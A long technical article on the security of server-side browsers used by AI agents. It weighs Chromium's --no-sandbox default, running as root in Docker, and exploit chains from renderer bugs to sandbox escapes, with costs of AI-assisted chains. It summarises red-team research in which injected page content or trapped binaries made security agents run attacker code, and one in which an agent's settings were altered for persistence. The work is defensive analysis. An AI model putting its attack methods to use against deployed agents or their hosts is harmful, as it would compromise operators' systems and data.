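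The first reason is inaccurate for an ordinary container, where Docker's profile blocks the calls and an operator can replace it. The second is the better argument, and probably the one most developers would give. A container limits what an attacker can reach, but the attacker can still reach everything inside it, which in the example deployment includes the API key and the mounted project folder. The guide nevertheless recommends Docker for "security-sensitive scenarios". Playwright's *Configuration* page for the MCP server lists both `--sandbox` and `--no-sandbox` without stating which is the default.

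Other agent tools make the decision automatically. Browser Use turns the sandbox on except in Docker. In its parameter list, an option that disables the browser's security features has a warning sign and the words "not recommended" beside it, but the exception for Docker is only a note in brackets. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, runs its browser in a separate container, and the change *fix: sandbox browser docker no-sandbox rollout* passes that container a variable that turns Chrome's sandbox off. It also makes existing containers rebuild, so users get the new setting when they upgrade. OpenClaw calls these "sandbox browser" containers, which could easily lead users to assume that the browser's own sandbox is on.

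In May 2026 Garry Tan, who maintains the agent toolkit gstack, rejected a proposal to disable the sandbox everywhere. According to the GitHub discussion, the proposal had fixed a hang on WSL2, the system for running Linux inside Windows, but Tan called it "too broad" because it would also have silently weakened browsers on Macs, where the sandbox works. He instead merged a version that disables the sandbox only for root on Linux and WSL2. This protects desktop users, but containers run as root by default, so an agent on a server would typically still lose the sandbox.

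| Tool | Browser sandbox by default | Advice that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright library | Off, for any account | Its error message prefers fixing the environment |
| Playwright Docker image, 1.57 | Off, and runs as root | Testing and development only; not for untrusted websites |
| Playwright MCP Docker image, per Mintlify | Off, though it runs as an unprivileged user | Always pass the flag in Docker |
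| Browser Use | On, except in Docker | None beside the setting |
| OpenClaw browser container | Off | None in the change note |
| gstack, per GitHub | On, except for root on Linux and WSL2 | Disabling it everywhere is "too broad" |

### Whether an agent can keep to trusted sites

Playwright's documentation makes an exception for trusted websites, where developers can run the browser as root without the sandbox because they "trust the code which will run on the browsers". *Three ways you can run Playwright in Docker*, from Browserless, a company that sells hosted browsers, likewise accepts disabling the sandbox only for someone who fully trusts every page the browser loads. It calls `--no-sandbox` the common fix and running the browser as an unprivileged user with a suitable seccomp profile the safe one.

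The condition suits end-to-end testing, which Playwright was built for. In these tests, a developer's script opens the developer's own application, which usually runs on the same machine or a private test server. An attacker would first have to get code into that application, and anyone who could do that probably has easier ways to cause harm. For these users, the default chosen in 2020 reduced security only slightly and avoided a lot of trouble. But the person who was parsing external sites in May of that year shows that crawlers had the same problem from the beginning.

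The research agent in the example can't meet the condition, because it follows search results to pages that nobody at the company has seen. Checking each address first wouldn't be enough, because a reputable site can carry advertisements or scripts from other companies, and Chromium runs that code too.

An agent that tests a developer's own web application, like the local page on which the gstack proposal was tried out, may need only a single site. But unlike a test script, which opens the addresses written in it, an agent decides where to go as it works, and a misleading link or an injected instruction can send it to another site. The operator would therefore need something outside the model to keep the browser on the approved site.

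The tools' own allowlists don't reliably confine the browser to approved sites. Browser Use has an `allowed_domains` list, which its documentation describes as restricting navigation, but a page on an approved domain can still load scripts from other domains. Playwright MCP goes further with a list of the origins (roughly, sites) that the browser may request. However, its documentation warns that the list doesn't affect redirects, can be deliberately bypassed and isn't a security boundary. An approved page that redirects to an attacker's page would therefore defeat it.

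An agent can meet the trusted-sites condition if it works on pages that its operator controls, those pages load nothing from outside, and the network blocks the browser from connecting anywhere else, as with an internal testing tool. An agent that reads the web for its users is browsing untrusted sites, so the warnings in Playwright's and Chromium's documentation apply to it even when its tools have already turned the sandbox off.

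## From a malicious page to code execution, with and without the sandbox

An agent that reads the open web may load a hostile page during any task. A single bug rarely gives the page's author control of the machine, because Chrome has several barriers and a bug usually gets an attacker past only one. Attackers therefore combine bugs into an exploit chain, in which each bug makes the next one reachable. A full chain starts with a web page and ends with the attacker's code running outside the browser sandbox. With `--no-sandbox`, an attacker can skip the last part of the chain, the sandbox escape.

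### The stages of an attack

An attack usually starts with a memory bug, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. V8's compilers are a common source. If a JavaScript function has only ever added whole numbers, V8 compiles a fast version that leaves out the steps for handling anything else. A bug in the compiler can make it leave out a necessary step too. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security company Calif, describes a chain that begins with such a bug. One of V8's compilers left out a record that the garbage collector, the part of V8 that frees unused memory, needs to identify an object as still in use. V8 then freed the object while the page's script could still reach it. An attacker can fill the freed memory with other data, which V8 will treat as the old object.

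The attacker then turns this bug into reliable control of V8's memory. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for a similar bug in Firefox. The bug makes the JavaScript engine confuse one type of data with another, which reveals where objects are in memory. With those addresses, the attacker can read and write memory at will. In Chrome, the V8 sandbox confines this control to V8's own region of memory, so the attacker needs another bug to reach memory outside it.

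That other bug may be outside V8. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a chain that the security company XBOW built with the help of AI agents. The chain left V8's region through a flaw in Chrome's handling of animated images. The V8 sandbox worked as designed, but other code in the renderer trusted data that it doesn't protect. After this stage, the attacker runs native code in the renderer, meaning machine instructions of their choice.

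If the browser sandbox is on, this code still can't open files or connect to the network, so the attacker needs a sandbox escape. The published chains escaped through different parts of Chrome. XBOW's used a bug in Crashpad, Chrome's crash reporter, which runs without a sandbox. Calif's went through the GPU process, and one that Anthropic published in October 2026 went through the browser process. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), one bug revealed the browser process's memory layout, and another, in a sign-in feature, let the attacker run code there.

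With `--no-sandbox`, an attacker who gets native code running in the renderer needs no further exploit, because that code already has all the powers of the account that started Chrome. It can open files, start programs and connect to other machines. In the example deployment, the attacker could immediately read and change everything in the company's project folder. Researchers usually demonstrate this control by making a web page open the computer's calculator, but an attacker could start any other program the same way.

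### Severity ratings assume the sandbox

Google rates the severity of each Chrome vulnerability, and many operators use such ratings to decide how quickly to update. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* reserve the highest rating, Critical, for bugs that let an attacker read or write anything on the underlying system with the user's full privileges. A bug that lets an attacker run code "within the confines of the sandbox" rates High. A bug that only helps an attacker escape from an already compromised renderer usually rates High too, because it is useless on its own, but a complete chain combining the two is Critical.

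Under the guidelines, memory corruption in the GPU process is rated High on platforms where that process has a sandbox, and Critical where it has none and a web page can trigger the bug directly. By the same reasoning, a High-rated renderer bug becomes Critical for anyone who runs Chrome with `--no-sandbox`. Chromium's developers rate bugs for Chrome as Google ships it, so they don't make this adjustment. They suggest that vendors of other Chromium-based products use the guidelines to rate bugs in their own releases, and the operator of an unsandboxed agent browser should do the same.

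The September zero-day in V8, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-87491, shows that a severity rating can be misleading. Google rated it Medium although attackers were already exploiting it. Help Net Security describes it as an out-of-bounds write, which means V8 could write past the end of the memory set aside for an object. The guidelines list memory corruption in V8 under High, but they lower the rating when something, such as unusual user interaction, makes a bug harder to exploit. Google published no further detail, so the reason for the Medium rating isn't known. Jihyeon Jeong of Seoul National University reported the bug on 6 August and received $2,500 for it.

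An operator who installs only High and Critical fixes promptly would have postponed this one. Under its guidelines, Google gives an exploited bug top priority whatever its rating and aims to fix it within seven days. For other bugs, it aims to get Critical fixes to all Chrome users in under 30 days and High fixes in under 60. An operator who follows that schedule with the sandbox off allows up to 60 days for High bugs that are effectively Critical on that server.

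The public descriptions of these bugs apply to Chrome with its sandbox on. CVE-2026-2441, which attackers exploited in February, let an attacker run code "inside a sandbox", according to the vulnerability record quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Malwarebytes' *Two critical Chrome flaws put users at risk on malicious websites* (2026) describes CVE-2026-85046, exploited in September, in much the same way. By contrast, CVE-2026-134401, which Google fixed on 23 November, let a malicious page run code outside the sandbox. Clubic's *Google corrige une rare faille critique dans Chrome* reports that Google rated it Critical but knew of no attacks using it. On a server running Chrome with `--no-sandbox`, all three bugs could give an attacker roughly the same powers.

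However, the phrase "inside a sandbox" can also make a single bug look more powerful than it is. The official record for CVE-2026-5873, another V8 bug, uses the same wording, as quoted in VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. The researcher who exploited it needed another bug to escape the V8 sandbox before any native code would run. So one of these V8 bugs may not be enough even when the browser sandbox is off.

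### How many Chrome zero-days attackers have used

Google patched eight Chrome zero-days in 2025. The Hacker News's count includes any that researchers had only demonstrated, whereas IBTimes Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) describes all eight as exploited in attacks. Google had patched another eight in 2026 by 9 November: one in February, two in March, one each in April and June, two in September and one on 9 November.

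By the start of December 2026, attackers seem to have exploited eight Chrome bugs that year, matching the total for all of 2025. On 30 November, Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026) described the November bug as the year's eighth, a count that comes from the security company SOCRadar and not from Google's release notes. Google then fixed 229 vulnerabilities on 1 December, 21 of them Critical. According to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026), Google's advisory doesn't report any active exploitation. Both yearly totals are minimum figures, since they leave out attacks that nobody detected.

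At least three of the eight bugs from 2026 were in V8. Others were in the code for CSS (the language that describes a page's appearance), graphics and XML. Servers running Chrome with `--no-sandbox` still have the V8 sandbox, but it protects much less against bugs outside V8.

Google rarely publishes who used these exploits or what else was in their exploit chains. Attackers who used a bug that runs code only inside the sandbox against ordinary Chrome users must also have had a sandbox escape, or wanted only data that the renderer already held. The escape could have used an operating system bug, which a count of Chrome zero-days wouldn't include.

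### What it costs to build a chain

In 2026 a researcher at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Chromium inside Discord, a chat application, and the company published unusually detailed costs for the attack. The copy was version 138, nine major versions behind. Discord's main window ran without a sandbox, so the attack needed only two bugs. One was CVE-2026-5873, which Google had already fixed in Chrome 147, so the model could study the public code of the fix. The other was a way out of the V8 sandbox, already disclosed in Chromium's bug tracker.

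The attempt took about a week, $2,283 in model usage and around 20 hours of the researcher's time, and produced a page that opened the calculator. Much of the money went on 27 failed approaches across 22 sessions. The model couldn't reliably choose a workable bug, so the researcher eventually chose one for it. Otherwise the researcher mostly stopped sessions that were making no progress and suggested better targets, and never touched the debugger.

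Calif's chain, at the other end of the range, took three people working part-time three months to build. It used five bugs to get from a web page to the GPU process of a sandboxed Chrome. One of the three, who had practically no background in browser research, found all the bugs, and the team earned $117,000 in rewards from Google. They used AI models throughout, for example to tune the exploit until it worked almost every time, but insisted that people made the important decisions. When Claude got stuck moving the exploit from a test shell into the real browser, a single hint from the team solved the problem.

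These two results are hard to compare directly because the sandbox is only one of several differences between them. Hacktron attacked an old version with known bugs, while Calif had to find new bugs. Hacktron worked on macOS and listed a test build of Chrome 138 as the target in its technical notes, while Calif demonstrated its chain on Windows. Hacktron reported its model costs, and Calif reported elapsed time. The Discord attack also needed a way to load the malicious page in Discord's window, such as a flaw in Discord's own website. A web-browsing agent is easier to attack in this respect because it routinely opens pages from strangers.

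XBOW built its chain against a sandboxed beta version of Chrome in six days in August 2026, far less time than Calif's took, using OpenAI models that cost about $40,000 at API prices. Agents searched for bugs and developed the stages in parallel, while XBOW's researchers chose the targets and decided which parts to combine. XBOW's first submission to Google had taken two months. Google paid $250,000 for the six-day chain, the first full-chain reward under rules introduced in April. Before language models, according to Dolan-Gavitt, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. Calif similarly estimates that a top firm would have needed six months to a year of mostly full-time work.

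A more useful comparison splits each chain at the point where the attacker controls the renderer. With `--no-sandbox`, the attacker doesn't need the bugs after that point.

| Chain | Target | Bugs to control the renderer | Further bugs to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron | Outdated Chromium 138 on macOS, no sandbox | 2 | None needed |
| XBOW, per Dolan-Gavitt | Chrome Beta | 2 | 1 |
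| Anthropic, October 2026, per Mynavi News | Standard Chrome on macOS | 2 | 2 |
| Calif | Chrome on Windows | 3 | 2 |

Against an unsandboxed browser, XBOW could have stopped after two bugs instead of three, Anthropic after two instead of four, and Calif after three instead of five. Calif's dates give a rough idea of how much time the sandbox added. The team finished its renderer exploits within two weeks of finding the V8 bugs, demonstrated the whole chain in early May, and had a reliable version in June. The extra time can't all be due to the sandbox, because the team spent some of it improving reliability and had already found its first GPU bug in March.

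Calif's chain ended in the GPU process, which on Windows has its own sandbox, though a weaker one than the renderer's. Chromium's developers still put code execution in a weaker sandbox in their most severe category, along with code execution outside any sandbox. On Linux, the GPU process often has no working sandbox, so an attacker who reached it could do anything the account running Chrome can do. Calif also demonstrated a technique for the GPU stage on Linux, where it found the protections harder to defeat.

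### What AI models can do

In Anthropic's March 2026 experiments, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of Firefox vulnerabilities that Claude had found earlier and asked it to exploit them. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine in a stripped-down shell, which they compared to an unsandboxed content process (Firefox's equivalent of a renderer). To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file on the test machine and write its contents to another file. A sandboxed renderer can't do either without a sandbox escape.

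The team ran the test about 350 times, with varying hints. Anthropic reported two successes and a cost of about $4,000. The team repeated the experiment with five other Claude models, and none succeeded. Ben Asher and colleagues stressed that the exploit worked only because the test environment lacked some of a modern browser's protections, and that Claude wasn't yet writing full exploit chains. That was more reassuring for people with an ordinary browser than for operators who use `--no-sandbox`, since those operators have removed one of the same protections themselves, though Chrome's V8 sandbox would still have been an obstacle.

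The success rate rose sharply within a month. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. In another 29 cases it gained control of the processor's registers, which is most of the way to an exploit. These were again exploits for the JavaScript shell, so the numbers measure the model's skill at the stages before a sandbox escape.

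Mythos Preview also wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues report that for several browsers the model found and combined the bugs for the early stages without help. The researchers then worked with it to extend the results. One resulting web page could write directly to the operating system's kernel. The team described individual escapes and didn't name the browsers, because the bugs had no fixes yet.

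By October, Anthropic could name Chrome as a target. Its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attack chains by an unreleased research model, the first against Chrome. According to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, the Chrome exploit opened the calculator from a standard setup on macOS once a page loaded, with no further action by the user. Google assigned 62 CVE numbers to Anthropic's Chrome findings and had fixed them all by Chrome 156. Of these, 13 were sandbox escapes and 21 could help an attacker take over a renderer.

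These models can soon succeed at attacks they previously failed at. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't exploit the Linux kernel remotely even after several thousand scans, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the kernel's layers of defence. The October results include a remote attack that gives root, without a login, on Linux servers that use a particular networking feature.

### How much the sandbox still costs an attacker

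Carlini and colleagues distinguish between defences that make an attack tedious and defences that impose a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to weaken because models do tedious work quickly. The browser sandbox has elements of both. Without a usable bug, an attacker who controls a renderer can't open a file, however many times they try. But finding that bug takes a long search through a lot of code, and models have made this kind of search much easier.

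Recent results suggest that sandbox escapes are no longer especially rare. Anthropic's 13 escapes aren't far behind its 21 renderer bugs, although a listed bug isn't necessarily a working exploit. XBOW needed only one bug to escape the renderer's sandbox. It also isn't clear whether the escape is still the most expensive step. XBOW published only a total cost for the whole campaign, and each of the three sandboxed chains needed at least as many bugs to control the renderer as to escape its sandbox.

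Google paid XBOW $250,000 for a full chain that included a sandbox escape, while an exploit in v8CTF, Google's competition for attacks on V8, earns $10,000 according to Hacktron. The two programmes have different rules, so the 25-fold gap is only a rough guide to how hard it is to escape the sandbox. Hacktron's own experience is more direct evidence. Its researcher listed four other desktop applications that had old copies of Chromium with the sandbox enabled, all with known, unpatched sandbox escapes. Writing a third exploit seemed possible in theory, but the researcher "ran out of patience" guiding the model and chose Discord instead. The researcher put the chance of breaking into one of the sandboxed applications, Anthropic's Claude Desktop, at about 60% for a few thousand dollars.

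The sandbox deterred a skilled attacker with a small budget in 2026, even where the escapes were public. It would be less of an obstacle to a team with XBOW's skills and $40,000. Models released since Hacktron's test have probably narrowed the difference between these attackers, but either would still have to find and exploit at least one more bug to escape the sandbox, and make it work reliably with the others.

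Defenders use the same kind of tools. In early 2026, Google built a search system on its Gemini models that found a sandbox escape in Chrome. Carlini and colleagues expect such tools to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult transition. But turning the sandbox on does much less for an operator who doesn't also update Chromium, because the 13 escapes that Google fixed by Chrome 156 are now publicly known vulnerabilities on any server running an older build.

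## What running as root adds to a compromised browser

In the example deployment, Chromium runs as root with its sandbox off. If Chromium runs this way directly on the server, an attacker who takes over a renderer has unrestricted access to the machine. In a default Docker container, the attacker has less access because Docker removes most of root's powers before any program in the container starts. The attacker can still use the remaining powers to do damage outside the container, mainly through folders that it shares with the host.

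### Which of root's powers remain in a container

The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41 capabilities, and a root process on an ordinary host normally has all of them. Without exploiting another bug, it can load its own code into the kernel, inspect the memory of any other process, mount disks and change the firewall.

Docker leaves root with 14 capabilities by default. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* and Red Hat list the same 14, shown here without the `CAP_` prefix.

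| Capability | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `DAC_OVERRIDE` | Reading, writing and executing files regardless of their permissions |
| `CHOWN`, `FOWNER`, `FSETID` | Changing the owner or permissions of any file, and editing a setuid program without losing its setuid mark |
| `SETUID`, `SETGID` | Switching to any user or group |
| `SETPCAP`, `SETFCAP` | Adjusting which capabilities a process can pass on, and attaching capabilities to program files |
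| `KILL` | Sending signals to any process, for example to stop it |
| `NET_RAW`, `NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Building network packets by hand, and listening on port numbers below 1024 |
| `SYS_CHROOT`, `MKNOD` | Changing a process's root directory, and creating special files such as those that represent devices |
| `AUDIT_WRITE` | Adding records to the kernel's audit log |

These powers apply only to resources visible inside the container. `KILL`, for instance, doesn't let root kill processes on the host. Within the container, though, root can install packages, replace the agent's code and read any file, which is nearly everything an attacker would want. `NET_RAW` also has some effect outside the container, because containers on one host normally share a virtual network. Docker compares this to physical machines connected through an Ethernet switch. An attacker who can forge packets may therefore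 be able to impersonate a neighbouring container.

Docker removes the capabilities that would give a process control of the host. The most important is `SYS_ADMIN`, which covers mounting file systems and so many other operations that the manual says it can "plausibly be called 'the new root'". Docker also removes `SYS_MODULE`, which permits loading code into the kernel, `NET_ADMIN`, which permits changing the firewall, and `DAC_READ_SEARCH`, which lets a process open a file through an internal handle instead of a path. Docker's documentation says the system call for opening files this way caused an old container breakout. Docker's seccomp filter also blocks that call, mounting and module loading.

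Most programs could run with even fewer capabilities. Red Hat notes that the specification for runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, keeps only three. Docker recommends removing every capability a program doesn't explicitly need, and warns that its default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, either on their own or combined with a kernel bug.

### User ID 0 and the mounted folder

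Linux records a file's owner as a number, and by default Docker uses the same numbers inside a container as outside. As Berta, head of research at Dreamlab Technologies, explains, root in a container is therefore also root on the host, although it has fewer capabilities. This makes little difference as long as the container can access only its own files, but it matters once the operator mounts a folder from the host.

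If the project folder in the example deployment belongs to one employee and its permissions keep everyone else out, root in the container can still read and change everything in it, because `DAC_OVERRIDE` works on mounted files too. Any new file the attacker creates there belongs to the host's root. The attacker could also leave a setuid program in the folder, which would run as real root if somebody later started it on the host, unless the host ignores setuid bits on that file system. An unprivileged user can't create a program that runs as root.

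Ordinary files in a shared folder can also be dangerous. RedAmon, an AI agent for security testing, gives its container write access to a host folder that holds its tools' source code. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli et al., 2026) showed that an attacker inside the container can add code to those files. The added code remains when the operator discards the container, and it runs again when a new one starts. In this case the code runs only inside the container, but if a developer runs scripts from a shared folder directly on the host, an altered script would run there with the developer's rights.

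Docker can separate the two root accounts by remapping user IDs with user namespaces. In the example in Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, the host reserves 65,536 user IDs starting at 231072. Root in the container then becomes user 231072 on the host, which has no privileges and doesn't belong to any real user. If the attacker tried to open the employee's private folder under that ID, the kernel would refuse.

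Docker leaves remapping off by default. With remapping on, the operator has to set the folder's ownership in advance so that the agent can save its summaries, which gives an attacker the same access. Remapping doesn't work for containers that share the host's network, and turning it on hides the images and containers that Docker had already stored. Remapping changes very little inside the container, where the API key is as easy to read as before and Chromium still has user ID 0, so it still refuses to start with its sandbox on. Docker recommends running as an unprivileged user as the best protection and offers remapping for programs that have to run as root.

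### Four versions of the example deployment

The table compares what an attacker can do after taking over a renderer in four versions of the example. In all four, the agent program and Chromium share an account. The browser sandbox is off in the first three versions and on in the fourth, where the attacker has no sandbox escape.

| Attacker's aim | Root directly on the host | Root in a default container | Unprivileged user in that container | Unprivileged user, browser sandbox on |
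|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the API key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Chromium inherited it |
| Alter the agent's program | Yes | Yes | Only if the account can write to its files | No |
| Install software | Yes, for the whole machine | Yes, until the operator replaces the container | Only programs that work without root's powers | No |
| Write to the project folder | Yes, and to every other folder | Yes, as the host's root | Yes, if the agent can save its summaries there | No |
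| Reach the network | Yes, and change the firewall | Yes, and forge packets | Yes, through ordinary connections | Only through Chrome's network service |
| Attack the kernel | Normally needs no bug | Needs a bug; Docker's filter blocks some system calls | Needs a bug; same filter, and no capabilities | Needs a bug in the few calls that the renderer's filter allows |

Even a confined renderer inherits Chromium's environment variables, so the API key is exposed in every version. The operator has to keep the key out of that environment whichever account the browser uses.

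Moving the agent from the host into a default container greatly improves protection for the rest of the server. Switching to an unprivileged user inside the container helps less. The attacker can no longer write to the project folder as the host's root, or change the agent's program if root owns its files, but still has access to the key, the folder's contents and the network.

Chrome's sandbox protects much more than dropping root does, but Chrome won't run as root with the sandbox on. Being able to turn the sandbox on may be the strongest practical reason to stop using root. An operator who creates an unprivileged user but leaves `--no-sandbox` in place gets only the smaller benefit of dropping root.

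Unprivileged users can also gain root through a kernel bug. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) affected most kinds of Linux from kernel version 4.14, released in 2017. According to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), any local user could become root by altering the kernel's in-memory copy of a file they could read, four bytes at a time. The university announced the bug on 30 April 2026. By the next day it was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). The bug led Docker to block access to the kernel's cryptography functions. Before that change, an unprivileged browser process in a container on an unpatched host could have used the bug, but a sandboxed renderer would have had trouble reaching it because it can't open sockets of its own.

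A more ordinary way back to root is through the programs in the container image. Docker removes the active capabilities of a process that starts as an unprivileged user, according to Justin Cormack's description of a change to Docker's code (copy hosted by Co-op Cloud). But Project Atomic (2016), a container software project, showed that such a process could regain the default set by running a setuid program in the image. Letting the account use `sudo` without a password has the same effect. The operator can prevent this by starting the container with all capabilities dropped. According to Red Hat, processes inside then can't regain them, even through a setuid program.

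### How often agents run as root

Pasquini and colleagues examined 12 open-source AI agents that carry out security tests, such as searching a company's systems for weaknesses. Nine could run in containers and three had no isolation from the host. In all 12, the part that runs commands had administrative privileges. Several agents also had powers that Docker normally withholds, such as `NET_ADMIN`, which seven had. Two let their account use `sudo` without a password.

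The researchers found a way to reach the host from 10 of the 12 agents, including the three without isolation. Root alone was rarely enough. In one agent, AIRecon, the container shared the host's network, so an attacker inside it could contact the agent's control program on the host and have it run code there. Other agents gave a container access to the Docker service, which runs as root and can start new containers with any host folder mounted.

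These agents have a reason to use root that web-browsing agents lack, because many security-testing tools work with raw network packets. (Pasquini and colleagues write that Docker withholds `NET_RAW` by default, but the lists from Datadog and Red Hat include it.) The figure of 12 out of 12 therefore isn't good evidence of how many browser agents run as root. Playwright's official image runs as root by default, but an example for browser agents in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* creates an unprivileged user called `playwright`, so the browser doesn't need root to work.

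*Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026), a study of the code released with 1,388 papers at four leading security conferences, describes a case much closer to the example deployment. One package contains a crawler that opens external websites in a browser. Its build file never selects a user, so the container runs as root. The instructions also mount a writable folder from the host and give the container access to the host's display. Rani concludes that a page with a browser exploit could gain root inside the container and possibly a path to the host.

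Another package in the study had the same omission in its build file, but Rani treated it only as something to tidy up, because nothing in the documented workflow brings outside content into that container. The study includes no attacks on either package and no count of crawlers that run as root. But the comparison helps explain why a setting that is harmless in most containers is a problem for a browser.

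### If the unprivileged account already holds the keys

Pasquini and colleagues write that, in the design they recommend, whether commands run as root is "mostly irrelevant from the security perspective" unless the operator has also made other insecure choices, such as giving the container access to the Docker service. An attacker usually wants API keys, login cookies and source code, and the agent's account has to be able to use these whether or not it is root.

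One of their examples supports this well. The agent PentestGPT uses Anthropic's Claude Code to run its model, and the unprivileged account that carries out the agent's tasks also owns the folder with Claude Code's settings. An attacker with that account's powers can add a command to the settings, and Claude Code will run it at the start of every later session. The attacker takes over the agent without using root's powers. (This account could use `sudo` anyway.)

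STRIX, another of the 12, also ran its commands as root, but the researchers found no reliable way to steal its secrets or reach its host. Where an agent kept its secrets and how its parts were connected apparently mattered more than which account ran its commands.

The objection is correct for a container that holds nothing valuable, shares no folder with the host and has few connections to other systems. Pasquini and colleagues recommend building agents this way, so that one part holds the keys and makes the calls that need them, while another, in a separate container, runs commands and contacts the outside world. Root in that second container gives an attacker little more than the ability to damage a disposable environment and somewhat more of the kernel to attack.

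Running as root also adds little risk in the example deployment compared with running everything under one unprivileged account, since that account can still read the key and save to the folder. But it does add some, because the project folder is on the host, which is one of the insecure choices that make root matter. An attacker with root can change files in that folder that the agent's own account was not meant to change.

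Running the agent and the browser under separate accounts answers much of the objection without a second container. The agent runs under one account and keeps the API key and permission to save summaries. Chromium runs under another account that can't read the first one's private files, and its environment doesn't contain the key. An attacker who takes over the unsandboxed renderer can still read Chrome's files, including its cookies, and use the network, but can't read the agent's environment variables or rewrite its code.

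Dividing the agent's powers between accounts only works if the browser isn't root. Root could read the agent's files with `DAC_OVERRIDE` or stop the program with `KILL`. Docker withholds `SYS_PTRACE`, which would let root inspect another user's processes directly, but `SETUID` lets root switch to the agent's account and read the key from there. So dropping root may achieve little by itself, but it is necessary for this separation.

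Even with separate accounts, an attacker who controls the browser can read the cookies for any website the agent is logged in to, because they belong to the browser's account. The attacker also still controls what the model reads.

### An agent with a root shell

An attacker may not need a browser exploit if the agent can run commands. Many agents have a shell tool that passes the model's commands to the operating system. These commands normally run under the agent program's account, so in the example deployment they would run as root. If injected text on a page causes the model to run an attacker's command, the attacker gets everything the table lists for root in a default container. Chrome's sandbox would not prevent this, because the command runs outside Chrome.

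Pasquini and colleagues tested a related trick that doesn't depend on injected instructions, which they consider mostly ineffective against current models. They set up a server that appeared to contain valuable encrypted passwords, along with a program for decrypting them. The program had a deliberate memory bug, and opening the supplied password file triggered it and ran the attacker's code. The researchers reproduced 10 agents in a common test system and tried three such traps on each with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attacker's code ran in 97.8% of the 180 attempts. In the few failures, the model refused to begin the security test.

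A research agent would probably be harder to fool this way, because its job doesn't involve downloading and running unfamiliar programs. The security agents had been told to break into the server, and a password tool was the kind of thing they were looking for. Still, inspecting the program first didn't protect them, because it contained no obviously malicious code and its bug was of a kind that honest programmers often make.

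If an agent has a shell, moving only the browser to another account leaves this route open, because the shell still runs under the account that holds the API key. The developer would also have to run the shell commands under a non-root account that doesn't hold the key.

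## What tests of deployed server-side browsers found

The example deployment is invented, but researchers have found real servers that share its weaknesses. They usually get a server's browser to open a page they control, then record the browser's version. Some have also run exploits against live products. None of these tests shows how many of the browsers run as root.

### Old browsers behind popular websites

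The first large study of deployed server-side browsers dates from March 2021, before AI agents were common. In *Server-Side Browsers*, Musch, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) looked for websites that open addresses supplied by strangers, as a social network does to preview a link. They crawled the 100,000 most popular websites and left addresses pointing to their own server in form fields, URL parameters and the header that tells a site which page a visitor came from. Each address was unique, so they could trace a visit back to the site that caused it.

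The crawler loaded about 79,000 of the sites, and 4,850 of those later sent a request to the researchers' server. Most used simple programs that download a page without running its JavaScript. For 760 sites, a visitor to the researchers' server did run JavaScript, but some of these visitors were probably people who had noticed a strange address in their logs. The researchers therefore counted only visits within three minutes, allowing more time if the visitor showed signs of automation, such as a window larger on the inside than on the outside. That left 254 sites with a real browser on the server. Forms had triggered the visit on about two-thirds of them.

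A browser reports its version in its User-Agent header, which its operator can change. About a quarter of the automated requests contained obviously false information, such as listing Windows as the operating system when the browser's JavaScript reported Linux. So the researchers' page also tested for 590 JavaScript features that browsers had gained at different times. Chrome added `WeakRef` in version 84 and `AggregateError` in version 85, so a Chrome browser that has `WeakRef` but lacks `AggregateError` must be version 84. When the header, the JavaScript report and the feature test gave different versions, the researchers used the newest, which if anything made the browsers look safer than they were.

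More than half of the server-side browsers had not been updated in over six months. The most common version was Chrome 84, from July 2020. Chrome 88, which Google had only just replaced, made up 19% of the automated requests. Musch and colleagues classed Chrome 86 and older as vulnerable because proofs of concept for bugs in those versions were already public. By that standard, 168 of 254 sites (66%) were vulnerable. They did not count Chrome 87 and 88, though they thought a skilled attacker could probably have exploited those too by studying the fixes.

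The 66% counts old versions. The researchers didn't run real exploits, which they considered illegal and unethical, so they couldn't tell how many of the browsers had their sandbox on or ran in an isolated network. For Chrome 86, the bug report they cite has "full chain" in its title, so a browser sandbox might not have helped much on that version. The researchers also missed some browsers, such as those available only to logged-in users and those that took too long to visit.

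These figures are too old to apply to today's agents, but the researchers' explanation for the missing updates still holds. Like Playwright, Google's Puppeteer library was guaranteed to work only with its own version of Chromium, so users had to update the browser by hand.

### Version checks on browser agents

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) repeated the version check on eight well-known commercial agents in September 2025. They told each agent to visit a page that displays the browser's User-Agent header. Only Browserbase's Director had a badly outdated browser. It ran Chromium 124, which was 16 major versions behind and had 340 publicly listed vulnerabilities. Browserbase had updated it by mid-November.

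One in eight is much better than two in three, but the samples aren't comparable. Several of the eight agents run on the user's own computer, where Browser Use, for example, uses the installed copy of Chrome if there is one. The check also relied entirely on the header that Musch and colleagues had found unreliable, so an agent that disguised an old browser as a new one would have passed.

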